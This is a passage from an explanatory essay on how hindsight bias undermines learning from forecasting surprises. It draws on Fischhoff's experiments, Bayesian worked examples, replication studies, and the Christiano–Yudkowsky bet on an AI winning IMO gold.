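# How hindsight bias weakens learning from forecasting surprises

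## What a forecasting surprise is and what hindsight bias does to it

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overstate how likely they thought it was beforehand, or would have thought it was if asked. Psychologists also call it the "knew-it-all-along" effect. They have studied it since the early 1970s, and Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), put the number of scholarly papers on it at more than 800. In their example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president, then looks back after the November election and puts the August chance at 80% or more.

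Hindsight bias may keep forecasters from learning from surprises. Someone who gave an event a low probability and then watches it happen has good reason to think again. If she comes to feel that she more or less expected it, that reason seems to go away, and she may carry on forecasting as before. Hindsight bias is easy to demonstrate, but it is much harder to show that it impairs learning, and many writers have assumed that it does.

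### One missed forecast, two ways of looking back

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, were arguing about how AI progress would go and wanted a disagreement that events would settle soon. They found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave a probability of 8% that an AI would win a gold medal at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI reported gold-medal-level results from an experimental system. In a statement quoted by a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI stressed that the system was a general language model and not a specialised program for formal mathematics. A prediction market on the question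 later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Anyone who wants to know what Christiano expected can look it up. He gave the event about one chance in twelve, and it happened.

Another forecaster might have held the same view in 2021 and written nothing down. By the summer of 2025 she would have seen an AI reach silver-medal standard the year before and language models improve month by month. If a friend asked what she used to think, she would have to reconstruct the answer from what she knew by then. She might easily and sincerely say, "I thought it was possible, maybe one in four." Nothing suggests that Christiano misremembered anything, but memories of past views do fade. After the bet resolved, one reader commented under his post that they had lost track of the models of the world that had produced the disagreement.

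Christiano's 8% is a recorded forecast, a probability or estimate that someone wrote down before the outcome. The invented forecaster's "one in four" is a recalled forecast, which is what a person later says the forecast was.

Surprise also comes in two forms, recorded and felt. Recorded surprise measures how improbable the outcome was under the recorded forecast. It equals log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. An outcome forecast at 50% gives 1 bit, and one the forecaster was certain of gives none. Christiano's 8% comes to about 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's 16% to about 2.6. The difference of one bit is exactly the "epistemic credit" that Christiano had promised Yudkowsky if an AI won gold; if none had, Christiano would have received about an eighth of a bit, log2(0.92/0.84). Felt surprise is the sense that an outcome was unexpected, and researchers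 usually measure it with a rating, such as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The two can differ, so a person with a recorded surprise of 3.6 bits may feel little surprise.

Updating means revising a belief in light of new evidence. Christiano had written that an AI gold medal might move his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI here means AI with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution.

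Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the events. If a person is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Calibration learning means correcting later confidence after seeing how earlier forecasts turned out. For example, a forecaster finds that three in ten of her "10%" events happened and starts to say 30% for events of that kind.

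The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the gold medal question, Christiano scores (1 − 0.08)², or 0.85, and Yudkowsky scores 0.71, while a person who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. That comparison means little on one question, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives many events an 8% chance will score 0.85 on about one in twelve of them.

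### Fischhoff's 1975 experiment

The experiment that started this research appears in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), the reprint of a paper that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the campaign that the British began against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. Below it he listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

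One group, which Fischhoff called Before, read only the passage. Four After groups read the same passage plus a last sentence that gave each group a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of them read a false ending. Everyone then divided 100% probability among the four outcomes and rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered.

Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with four events and several student populations, which gave him 24 comparisons between people who had read that an outcome occurred and people who had not. In all 24, those who had read that the outcome occurred thought it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Among English-speaking students, the mean probability of a British victory was 33.8% for those given no ending and 57.2% for those who had read that the British won. False endings also raised the estimates. The probability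 of a Gurka victory was 21.3% for those given no ending and 38.4% for those who had read that the Gurkas won.

Fischhoff pointed out that this gap alone does not show bias, because a reader who learns that the Gurkas won has learned something about Gurkas and may be right to think such a victory likelier than she did before. So in a second experiment he told students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they had been able to set the endings aside, their answers would have matched the Before group's. But in 13 of 16 comparisons they still rated the outcome they had read about as likelier than the Before group did, and the average gap was 9.2 points, only slightly smaller than the original 10.8. When he asked other students to guess what people who did not know the outcome had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. These two results, unlike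 the first gap, show hindsight bias, because the students were factually wrong about how things look to someone who does not know the ending.

The ratings of the facts suggest why they could not tell. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated that fact's importance 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among those who had read no ending and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurka victory. Fischhoff argues that people combine an outcome with everything else they know about the event as soon as they hear it, so effortlessly that they do not notice. Afterwards, the evidence seems to have pointed to that outcome from the start.

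These experiments compared different people with one another. Studying forecasting requires comparing the same people's judgments at two moments, which Roese and Vohs call the memory design. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) ran the first such study, *I Knew It Would Happen*. Early in 1972 they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates. About three quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, with only 57% of students tending to recall lower probabilities.

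### The argument in four steps

From results like these Fischhoff drew a conclusion about learning. Taken apart, it runs as follows.

1. Knowing that something happened raises the recalled forecast.
2. A higher recalled forecast leaves less surprise.
3. Less surprise means less updating.
4. Less updating leaves calibration uncorrected.

Fischhoff made this argument at the end of his 1975 paper. When people try to understand past events, he wrote, they implicitly test the rules they use to interpret and anticipate the world. If in hindsight they systematically underestimate how much the past surprised them, they subject those rules to "inordinately weak tests" and presumably find little reason to change them. The knowledge of outcomes that makes people feel they understand the past may thus keep them from learning anything from it. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (Fischhoff, 1980),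 an essay on how historians and everyone else judge past events, repeats the passage almost word for word. The post *Hindsight bias* on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted his forecast, also includes the passage and recommends writing predictions down in advance.

That "presumably" is important. Fischhoff and Beyth acknowledged that a causal link "has not been established", though they thought it reasonable to speculate that people who misremember their forecasts go on forecasting badly. The evidence for the four steps is not equally strong, and any one step could fail while the others hold.

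The rise in the recalled forecast depends on forgetting. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, had students answer general-knowledge questions, showed them the correct answers and then asked them to recall what they had said. When they were asked right after seeing the answers, they remembered well and the distortion was slight. After an hour or so of other tasks, the distortion was clear, especially for answers they had found implausible. On average, students had given a probability of 13% to the correct answer that Aladdin was Chinese, but after learning that it was correct, they recalled having given it 25%. People forecast AI or elections over years, so those without a record of their forecasts have usually had time to forget them.

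The loss of surprise is partly arithmetic, because log2(1/p) falls as the recalled probability p rises. In the Nixon study, the students' original forecasts left plenty of surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, and 16% of those they had put at 5%. But they believed that hardly any of the events they recalled putting below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth inferred this loss of surprise from the recalled probabilities and did not ask students how surprised they felt, but a person can forget the number and still remember being startled. They suspected something similar. The trips produced less than many observers had expected, and students may have remembered their surprise at what failed to happen, which would explain why the bias was so weak for those events.

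To argue that less surprise means less updating, Fischhoff and Beyth relied on an assumption they stated only in a footnote, that learning from experience must be at least partly conscious. Someone could object that forgetting old beliefs does no harm as long as present ones are sound. Fischhoff and Beyth replied that present beliefs are usually not sound either, though they could support this only with their own reading of the evidence. Fischhoff's 1976 report adds another way hindsight bias could reduce learning. People who think they knew something all along see no need for the information that told them, and so have less reason to look for more. This is also plausible, but the experiments measured what people thought they had known, not what they went on to learn.

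The last link, from updating to calibration, may fail, because a person can revise their beliefs a great deal after a surprise and still be as overconfident as before.

### Learning about the world and learning about oneself

A surprise can teach a forecaster that the causes of such events are stronger or more common than they believed. It can also teach them that their probabilities may be less reliable than they seemed. Fischhoff touched on both lessons in the summary of his 1980 essay, where he wrote that people learn from the past which factors are important to understand, how good their understanding is, and how many surprises to expect.

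Before he knew the result, Christiano separated the two lessons, so that he could accept either one without the other. The first was about AI. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. The second was about his own forecasting. He thought his picture of the future was clear enough to justify being surprised by a gold medal, and wrote that if he was wrong about this, it would be general evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

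An example from Fischhoff and Beyth shows how hindsight bias can let someone learn about the world without learning how uncertain they were beforehand. An urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next is blue is 50%. The fifth is blue, which raises the chance of blue on the next draw above 50% (to about 57%, if every proportion was equally likely at the start). Suppose the person then says, "I always thought blue was a bit more likely." Her current belief about the urn is right, but she has forgotten that she had no idea which colour would come.

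Roese and Vohs make much the same distinction when they answer managers who see nothing wrong with knowing more after an event than before it. They say hindsight is useful when people apply it to present actions and future plans, but becomes an error when they apply it to what someone could have known at the time.

So a person who misremembers a forecast can still learn something about the world, because they can see the outcome and add it to what they know. But their learning can suffer, because how much they should distrust the theory behind the forecast depends on how badly it did. If the theory gave the outcome one chance in twelve and they remember it as one in four, they may distrust it less than they should. This is the damage Fischhoff had in mind when he described weak tests.

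Learning about one's own calibration has no such fallback. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes, so people who remember their probabilities as better than they were can't check it accurately. Checking it also takes many forecasts. Events given an 8% chance do sometimes happen, so one of them happening is only weak evidence that the forecaster is overconfident. Christiano himself called this kind of updating slow and wished for a larger portfolio of bets.

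People can also learn the wrong lesson from a false memory. Fischhoff described decision makers who are caught unprepared and then try to reconstruct what they knew. If the event now seems to have looked likely, they blame themselves for not acting on what they knew, when they may have known very little. Fischhoff and Beyth gave a numerical example. A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% resolves to be doubly prepared for events she puts at 50%, and is caught unprepared again when the next event she puts at 30% happens.

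## How a misremembered forecast changes the lesson

Whether a false memory does any damage depends on which part of the forecast a person misremembers. For example, a hypothetical forecaster considers two views of how quickly a technology will develop. On the slow view, a certain milestone has a 5% chance of arriving within two years, and on the fast view it has a 30% chance. She gives the slow view an 80% chance of being right and the fast view 20%, so her forecast for the milestone is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. The milestone then arrives within the two years.

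### What she should conclude

An event is evidence for whichever view made it more likely. Imagine 100 technologies like this one, 80 of them slow and 20 fast. Four of the slow ones (5%) and six of the fast ones (30%) reach the milestone. She now knows that hers is one of those ten, six of which are fast, so her belief in the fast view should rise from 20% to 60%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The new belief in a view is the old belief multiplied by the chance of the event on that view and divided by the overall forecast, which here is 20% × 30/10, or 60%. Because she divides by the forecast, a lower forecast means a bigger change in belief if the other numbers stay the same. This is the arithmetic behind Fischhoff's claim that less surprise means less updating. Her recorded surprise is log2(1/0.10), about 3.3 bits.

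Surprise alone isn't enough to change her mind between the two views, though. If both had given the milestone a 5% chance, reaching it would have been a 4.3-bit surprise but no reason to move from 20%. It would instead have given her reason to suspect that both views were missing something.

### Misremembering what the slow view allowed

Suppose she draws no conclusion when the milestone arrives and comes back to it a year later. She still remembers favouring the slow view by four to one. But she has since read several accounts of how the milestone came about, none of which depend on the technology moving fast, and she now remembers thinking that the milestone had a 25% chance of happening if the slow view was right.

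Her recalled forecast is then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 30%, or 26%, and the surprise falls to 1.9 bits. Her belief in the fast view rises only from 20% to 20% × 30/26, or 23%, when it should have tripled. The milestone was six times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one, but she remembers it as only 1.2 times as likely. This is one of Fischhoff's weak tests, because she remembers the slow view's poor forecast as almost as good as the fast view's.

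The mistake may stay hidden for a while. If someone asks her about a second, similar milestone, she will say 26%, because she now thinks such milestones are fairly likely on either view. With an accurate memory she would have said 20%, so her answer barely shows that she has failed to learn. The mistake does more harm when she forecasts something on which the two views still disagree. If an event has a 2% chance on the slow view and a 50% chance on the fast one, she should say 31%, but she will say 13%.

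### Misremembering what she believed

Now suppose she updates correctly when the milestone arrives, moving to 60% on the fast view. A year later, a friend asks what she used to think, and she says she had always leaned towards the fast view, at about 60%. Her recalled forecast for the milestone is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%, and the surprise is 2.3 bits.

Her view of the technology is sound, since the evidence supports 60%, but she is wrong about how well she forecast. She thinks she expected the right outcome and her forecast was only a little low, when she had put the odds at four to one against it.

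Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?*, proposed a model, called RAFT, of how people could come to misremember a forecast. In the model, people update their knowledge when they learn an outcome, and if they cannot retrieve their old judgment, they rebuild it from the updated knowledge. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias: How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past*, illustrate this with a colleague named Peter, who bet that Al Gore would win the 2000 American presidential election. Peter later forgot the bet and recalled having picked George W. Bush.

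In their reconstruction, Peter had compared the candidates on a few cues, starting with the one he trusted most, and had decided on the first that separated them. He knew that people thought Gore lacked charisma but had no opinion about Bush's, so he could not use that cue and predicted a Gore win because Gore's party held the presidency. After Bush won, Peter inferred that Bush was charismatic. When he went through the cues again, charisma favoured Bush, and he never reached the question of which party held the presidency. He mistook this new judgment, made with better information, for a memory of his original forecast.

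The forecaster can make another mistake. If she believes she held 60% before the milestone, then the milestone looks like evidence she has yet to take into account. Someone who really had held 60% beforehand should have moved to 60% × 30/20, or 90%. So if she works out what the milestone implies, and reasons correctly from her false memory, she ends up at 90%, having counted the milestone twice.

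| What she remembers | Recalled forecast | Surprise | Belief in the fast view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 10% | 3.3 bits | 60% |
| The slow view allowed 25% | 26% | 1.9 bits | 23% |
| She already held the fast view at 60% | 20% | 2.3 bits | 60% |
| The same, and she counts the event again | 20% | 2.3 bits | 90% |

*Belief Bias Identification* (2024) describes such errors with a model in which a person applies Bayes' rule after raising the strength of the evidence to some power. A power of 1 is correct, a lower one gives the evidence too little weight, and a higher one gives it too much. The forecaster's evidence favoured the fast view by 6 to 1. Her answer of 23% corresponds to a power of about 0.1, and her answer of 90% to a power of exactly 2. The model describes behaviour, not the reasoning behind it. An observer who knew only her belief before and after could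 see that she had learned too little, but not whether the cause was faulty memory or stubbornness.

### When raising the recalled forecast is reasonable

Some philosophers think people are often right to look back this way. If so, some of the apparent distortion in these examples isn't distortion.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, Brian Hedden points out that people can be unsure what their evidence supported, and that the outcome is a clue. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the calculation puts an exposed person's chance of the cancer at 99.9%, and the other puts it at 0.1%. If the person then gets the cancer, the analyst should become more confident that the first version was right, and therefore that the data had pointed to cancer all along.

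The forecaster could say the same about the slow view. Perhaps she was never sure what it implied, and her 5% was the average of 1% and 9%, which seemed equally plausible. The milestone is nine times as likely under 9% as under 1%, so she should now raise the slow view's figure to about 8%. Hedden's argument supports that revision. But her belief in the fast view should still go to 60%, because her 5% already allowed for both possibilities. If she weighs the same milestone using the new 8%, she gets 48%, which is wrong because she raised the figure in response to that milestone.

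In *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, a LessWrong post that builds on Hedden's paper, Kevin Dorst (2024) makes a similar case about a person's own opinions. People are often unsure exactly how confident they were. If they trust their judgment at all, they should think they were more likely to have been confident of things that turned out true. So when an event happens, they should raise their estimate of how much they expected it.

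Dorst's argument is sound, but the shift it justifies can be small. Suppose the forecaster wrote nothing down and thinks she would have said either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. Her best guess is 10%. If events she puts at 15% happen three times as often as events she puts at 5%, then after the milestone is reached, she is three times as likely to have said 15% as 5%, and her best guess rises to 12.5%. She could justify 26% only if she had been far less sure of her own opinion, for example if she could not say whether her estimate had been zero or 26%.

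Commenters on the post objected that what she said at the time is fixed, and that filling it in from later knowledge will make her look like a better forecaster than she is. One compared it to seeing the answers to an exam and claiming to have known them when sitting it. Dorst replied that shifting the estimate makes it worse only if it was accurate to begin with. He also accepted that someone who knows exactly what her probability was should not shift at all, and that people may shift further than they should. The disagreement is therefore about people who never gave a number, since neither side has a reason to recall a recorded forecast of 10% as 26%.

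### Twenty forecasts instead of one

A single miss is weak evidence about calibration, so suppose the forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 10% chance. If she is well calibrated, about two should happen, and the chance of six or more is only about 1%. Six happen, so she should conclude that she has been underestimating the chances of unlikely events.

Her Brier score shows the same thing. The squared gap is 0.9², or 0.81, for each of the six events that happened, and 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the other fourteen. Her score is the average over all twenty, 0.25. If she had said 30% every time, her score would have improved to 0.21. She would have needed only a better idea of how often such things happen, not any knowledge of the individual events.

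If she misremembers her forecasts as 40% for the six events that happened and 5% for the rest, the squared gaps become 0.36 and 0.0025, and her score is 0.11. By that score she is a good forecaster, and much better than someone who gives every event 30%.

Her misremembered forecasts also make her look skilled at telling which events would happen. She actually gave every event the same probability, but she remembers giving 40% to those that happened and 5% to those that didn't. If she checks her calibration from memory, she will naturally conclude that she was too timid and should be bolder next time.

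The forecaster doesn't remember thinking that any of the events that happened were unlikely. Fischhoff and Beyth found roughly the same pattern when their students recalled their predictions about Nixon's trips. In *Hindsight*, Fischhoff (1974) warned that a past that seems free of surprises may well be a sign of a future full of them.

People seem to have missed the lesson about their own limits after the Oregon State Penitentiary let out a convicted murderer, Carl Bowles, on an overnight pass in the spring of 1974. Bowles had been a model prisoner, but he absconded. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Anyone who reads the record that way learns only to refuse passes to prisoners who are obviously going to escape, which does not help a warden. The other possible lesson is that nobody can predict very well what a released prisoner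 will do, and that a prison should either accept the risk openly or change the system to reduce it. To learn that, people have to remember that Bowles had looked safe. Similarly, *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, by Biais and Weber, presents a model which implies that investors who forget how little they knew will underestimate how much prices move.

### Which of these the four-step argument needs

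Hindsight bias can lead forecasters to update too little, to update correctly but without any self-correction, or to update too much. Fischhoff's four-step argument requires the first case, in which a forecaster misremembers what the slow view allowed and keeps trusting that view when they should have lost most of their confidence in it.

If she misremembers only her own earlier belief, the third step in Fischhoff's chain, from less surprise to less updating, fails because she has already updated fully. Her calibration still goes uncorrected, since she is checking it against forecasts she never made. That is enough to support Fischhoff's worry about people who never learn how reliable they are, even though her updating is unaffected. If she counts the milestone twice, the first two steps hold as he described them, but in the third she updates too much instead of too little.

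The size of the drop in surprise does not show whether people updated too little, too much or by the right amount. A fall from 3.3 bits to 1.9 accompanied far too little updating, while a fall to 2.3 accompanied either the right amount or far too much. Labelling the error hindsight bias does not identify its effect on learning either, because Roese and Vohs apply the term to any combination of a distorted memory, a changed belief about how likely the event objectively was, and a changed belief about one's own ability to predict. Blank and Nestler's *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias* compares three models of how the bias arises. Two of them, including RAFT, deal with memory, and the third deals with how probable people judge an outcome to have been once they know it. Comparing recorded with recalled forecasts can show that 10% has become 26% or 20%, but to find out how that affected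 learning, the experimenter also has to ask what people now believe and how they forecast the next event.

Timing also matters. The forecaster ended up at 23% because she put off thinking about the milestone until her memory had changed. If she had done the sum on the day, she would have reached 60%, and a later slip of memory about the slow view would have done no harm unless she redid the sum. But Fischhoff thought that people reinterpret what they know as soon as they hear the outcome. If he is right, doing the sum promptly would help less, because her memory of the 5% may change before she can use it.

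## Does hindsight reduce surprise, or surprise reduce hindsight?

Fischhoff and Beyth did not measure how surprised people felt, so the influence may run both ways. Knowing an outcome may reduce people's surprise at it, but a strong surprise may also prevent hindsight bias, because remembering it might keep them from recalling their forecast inaccurately.

When hindsight moves a probability from 10% to 26%, the loss of surprise depends on how people turn probabilities into feelings. Measured in bits, surprise falls from 3.3 to 1.9, about two fifths. Mellers, Fincher and colleagues (2013), in *Surprise*, instead start from one minus the probability a person gives the outcome. On that measure, surprise falls only from 0.90 to 0.74, less than a fifth. In their theory, surprise multiplies disappointment and elation, so hindsight bias should weaken both. Fans who tell themselves that their team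 never had a chance would feel the defeat less. Their experiments with gamblers, basketball players and spellers support the link between surprise and emotion, but the effect of hindsight bias on these emotions remains a prediction.

### Results that look obvious afterwards

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff measured how surprised people felt by experimental results in *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). Participants read the designs of several scientific experiments. The hindsight group also read the results, while the foresight group considered the same results hypothetically. According to Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, the hindsight group found the results less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate.

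The foresight group was asked to suppose that the result had occurred, so both groups had the same evidence to reason from and should have given much the same answers. If the foresight group had simply guessed what would happen, a gap between the groups would prove little, because someone who knows that an experiment worked has good reason to expect it to work again.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Fischhoff asked the hindsight group to explain how the study could have produced the opposite result. The bias shrank but did not disappear. Part of the evidence that it shrank comes from comparing groups across the two experiments, which is weaker than comparing groups within one.

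Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the first experiment with 608 people and found an average effect of d = 0.40, meaning that the group averages differed by 0.40 standard deviations on average. With a gap of that size, the average person who knew a result gave a higher answer than about 66% of those who did not.

That figure measures what people expected to happen if someone ran the study again, so it is better evidence that hindsight changes expectations than that it reduces the surprise people feel. It also doesn't fit neatly with Fischhoff's worry that people update too little, since those who knew the result drew a stronger conclusion from it than those who only supposed it.

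Munnich and colleagues measured surprise and expectations in two experiments, the first with 112 paid online workers and the second with 166 psychology students. Everyone read about four published studies, including one on television and delayed speech in toddlers. One group explained the finding without knowing it was real, another read the finding and explained it, and a third read both the finding and an explanation. All of them then explained how the study could have turned out differently.

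Among the online workers, those who did not know the findings gave the highest average surprise ratings for all four studies, but the groups differed significantly on only one. Among the students, those who had read a finding and its explanation were instead slightly more surprised, on average, than those who had read neither. For a study of people who change their exam answers, the two groups' average ratings were 3.03 and 2.68 on a five-point scale.

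Munnich and colleagues suspect they removed the bias by accident, because every participant explained an alternative outcome right after explaining the real one. They couldn't check this, since no group skipped the alternative explanation. The groups were also small, with about 37 online workers in each, so a true effect of 0.40 between two groups would reach statistical significance in a given study less than half the time. These null results are therefore weak evidence against Slovic and Fischhoff's finding.

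Munnich and colleagues found that people who felt more surprised by a finding were less confident that it would repeat. The correlations ran from −0.24 to −0.47 among the online workers, and among the students, three of the four were negative and significant. Preserving surprise therefore does not guarantee learning, because a surprised reader may doubt the finding instead of revising the belief it contradicts.

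### Two replications that disagree

Chen and colleagues also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment from 1975, in which students who had read how a historical event ended tried to answer as if they had not. They found an average effect of d = 0.60 among 890 people. But Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

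An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons found an effect of d = 0.12, with a reported 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The interval probably contains a misprint, because an interval for d should be roughly symmetric around the estimate. If the lower end is wrong, the true effect could be zero. If the upper end is right, the effect in this sample was well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found.

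Earlier research suggests a typical effect between the two. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, equivalent to a d of about 0.34. The true average may be lower, because the studies were all published and researchers who find no effect often don't publish.

Sample size might explain part of the disagreement, because splitting 431 people among several groups makes a modest effect easy to miss in any one comparison. But pooling the comparisons should have recovered most of the lost precision, and the pooled effect was still small.

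The participants and the material may matter more. Fischhoff's passages concern obscure events, and readers in different countries may differ in how plausible they find the possible endings and how much attention they pay to the single sentence that gives the ending. Pohl and colleagues (2002), in *Hindsight Bias Around the World*, tested 225 internet users from four continents and found a large bias in every sample except the Germans and the Dutch, who showed none. They thought peculiarities of the material and the participants might explain the exception. The same could be true of the Brazilian result, though neither replication tested this.

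FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists another failed replication of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, by Pinto (2024). This study has the same unusual extension, on symptoms of depression, and may come from the same Brazilian project, so counting it as a second independent failure would probably exaggerate the evidence against Fischhoff.

In all three attempts, people tried to ignore what they knew. A failure with this design counts against the first step of Fischhoff's argument in its hypothetical form, but it does not show that forecasters accurately remember their own forecasts months or years later.

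### Outcomes too surprising to have foreseen

Some people react to an event by insisting that they could never have predicted it. *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky, 1997) reports three experiments that found the usual bias when outcomes caused low or moderate surprise. When outcomes were highly surprising, the bias reversed, and people who knew the outcome judged it less foreseeable than people who did not.

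Ofir and Mazursky argue that people use surprise as a clue to their former state of mind. A strong surprise alerts them that the outcome is very different from what they knew, so they look for an explanation instead of absorbing the outcome automatically and without noticing, as Fischhoff thought people do.

Mazursky and Ofir first reported the reversal in 1990. Mark and Mellor (1994) disputed it, calling it "purported" in the title of their reply. Ofir and Mazursky answered in 1996, before publishing the three experiments.

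Pohl and colleagues found something similar but weaker. After their internet study, they had 35 people in China and 20 in Germany rate how surprising the items were. Only the less surprising items had produced hindsight bias, but there was no general reversal for the more surprising ones.

If the same people show hindsight bias and then rate their surprise, the bias may already have lowered the ratings. A correlation between low surprise and strong bias would then be weak evidence of which caused the other. The ratings from China and Germany avoid this problem because they came from separate raters in a follow-up, so they describe the items rather than the state of mind of the people whose bias Pohl and colleagues measured. But 55 raters in two countries are a small sample for judging how surprising the items were to users on four continents, and the more surprising items may have differed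 in other ways, such as being harder to believe.

Comparisons between cultures show how hard it is to tell whether surprise reduces hindsight bias or hindsight bias reduces surprise. Mellers and colleagues describe a study by Choi and Nisbett (2000) in which East Asians felt less surprised than Westerners when an outcome contradicted their expectations, such as a generous seminary student behaving selfishly, and also showed more hindsight bias. Perhaps they were less likely to notice that their views had changed because they were less surprised, or perhaps hindsight bias reduced their surprise. Mellers and colleagues suggest that a habit of explaining events by many connected causes makes it easier to account for the unexpected, which could produce both results. The difference in bias may also be unreliable. According to Pohl and colleagues, Heine and Lehman (1996) found that Japanese participants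 had marginally less hindsight bias than Canadians in one study and about the same amount in another.

### Explaining the surprise away

*Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?* (Ash, 2006) describes Pezzo's (2003) proposal that hindsight bias comes from successfully making sense of an outcome. On this account, an outcome that fits a person's expectations already makes sense, so it prompts no search for an explanation and causes no bias. An unexpected outcome does prompt a search, and if the person finds a good explanation, their picture of the situation changes to favour what happened. When they later try to recall their forecast, they rebuild it from the new picture and overestimate how much they expected the outcome.

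If people can't find an explanation for a surprising outcome, it still seems strange. They have no new understanding of events to reconstruct their original forecast from, and they take their remaining surprise as a sign that they did not expect the outcome.

Surprise can both cause hindsight bias and be reduced by it. The initial surprise prompts a search for an explanation, and a successful search reduces the surprise the person feels afterwards. A surprise rating made on hearing the news may therefore measure something different from one made a week later. Müller and Stahlberg (2007) combined the two roles that earlier researchers had given to surprise. In their model, surprise starts the search for an explanation, and people also use it to estimate how far their forecast was from the outcome.

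Other research supports the idea that explanations reduce surprise. Foster and Keane's *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* defines surprise as a sense of how hard an outcome is to explain. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Maguire, Maguire and Keane (2011) in which participants read about someone who overslept on the day of an important meeting. Those who read that a power cut had stopped the alarm found the oversleeping less surprising than did those who thought up their own explanations. In another experiment, Wong (1995) gave people the results of 12 studies of teaching methods, some of them reversed. The results seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation.

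Ofir and Mazursky also think that surprised people look for explanations, but they argue that the search interrupts the automatic process that causes hindsight bias. Pezzo argues that the bias comes from a successful search. Both accounts imply less bias after a shocking event that nobody can explain. If the event is shocking at first but easy to explain by the next morning, Pezzo's account implies more bias, while Ofir and Mazursky's still implies less.

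In a study of 133 students, Ash tested Pezzo's account against two others. The students read a story about a coming tennis match or an ancient battle, with equal evidence for each side, and marked a line to show who they thought would win. They then learned the result. One group read nothing more, another read an argument that supported the actual winner, and a third read an argument for the loser. The arguments only reminded students of facts from the story. The students rated their surprise and returned a week later to recall where they had put their marks.

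People who read the argument for the loser were the most surprised, and those who read the argument for the winner were the least. Across all three groups, the recalled marks moved towards the winner, from an average of −0.86 to 5.33 on a line that ran from −38.5 to 38.5 (d = 0.31, close to the typical effect in earlier studies). The accounts differ on how reading either argument should have changed the bias, compared with reading nothing more.

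| | Argument for the loser | Argument for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff: people absorb outcomes automatically | Less bias | More bias |
| Ofir and Mazursky: surprise is a warning | No bias, or a reversal | More bias |
| Pezzo: people explain surprises away | More bias | Less bias |
| What Ash found (d = 0.25 with no argument) | More bias, d = 0.48 | No change, d = 0.25 |

Ash concludes that the results fit Pezzo's account best. The results for the argument for the loser do fit, but under that account the argument for the winner should have reduced the bias, and it did not. Ash's explanation is that this argument hardly reduced surprise, though he admits that he is explaining the result after the fact and that the theory needs a clearer definition of surprise.

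The difference between the groups was also not statistically significant. Ash calculated that the experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting such a difference, and that he would have needed about four times as many students to have a reasonable chance. The larger bias in the most surprised group is a reason to run a bigger experiment, but it is not enough to reject either of the other accounts.

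Pezzo's stories also could not settle the question about extreme outcomes. The evidence was evenly balanced, so the average student began near the middle of the line, and the recorded surprise was typically about one bit whoever won. Felt surprise differed mainly because of what students read afterwards. Ofir and Mazursky could therefore be right about shocking outcomes even if Pezzo is right about close tennis matches.

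### Which surprises last

If people explain surprises away, they should most easily forget having been moderately surprised. A moderate surprise is strong enough to make someone look for an explanation, but usually mild enough that they find one. They may fail to explain an extreme surprise, and will then remember that they did not expect it.

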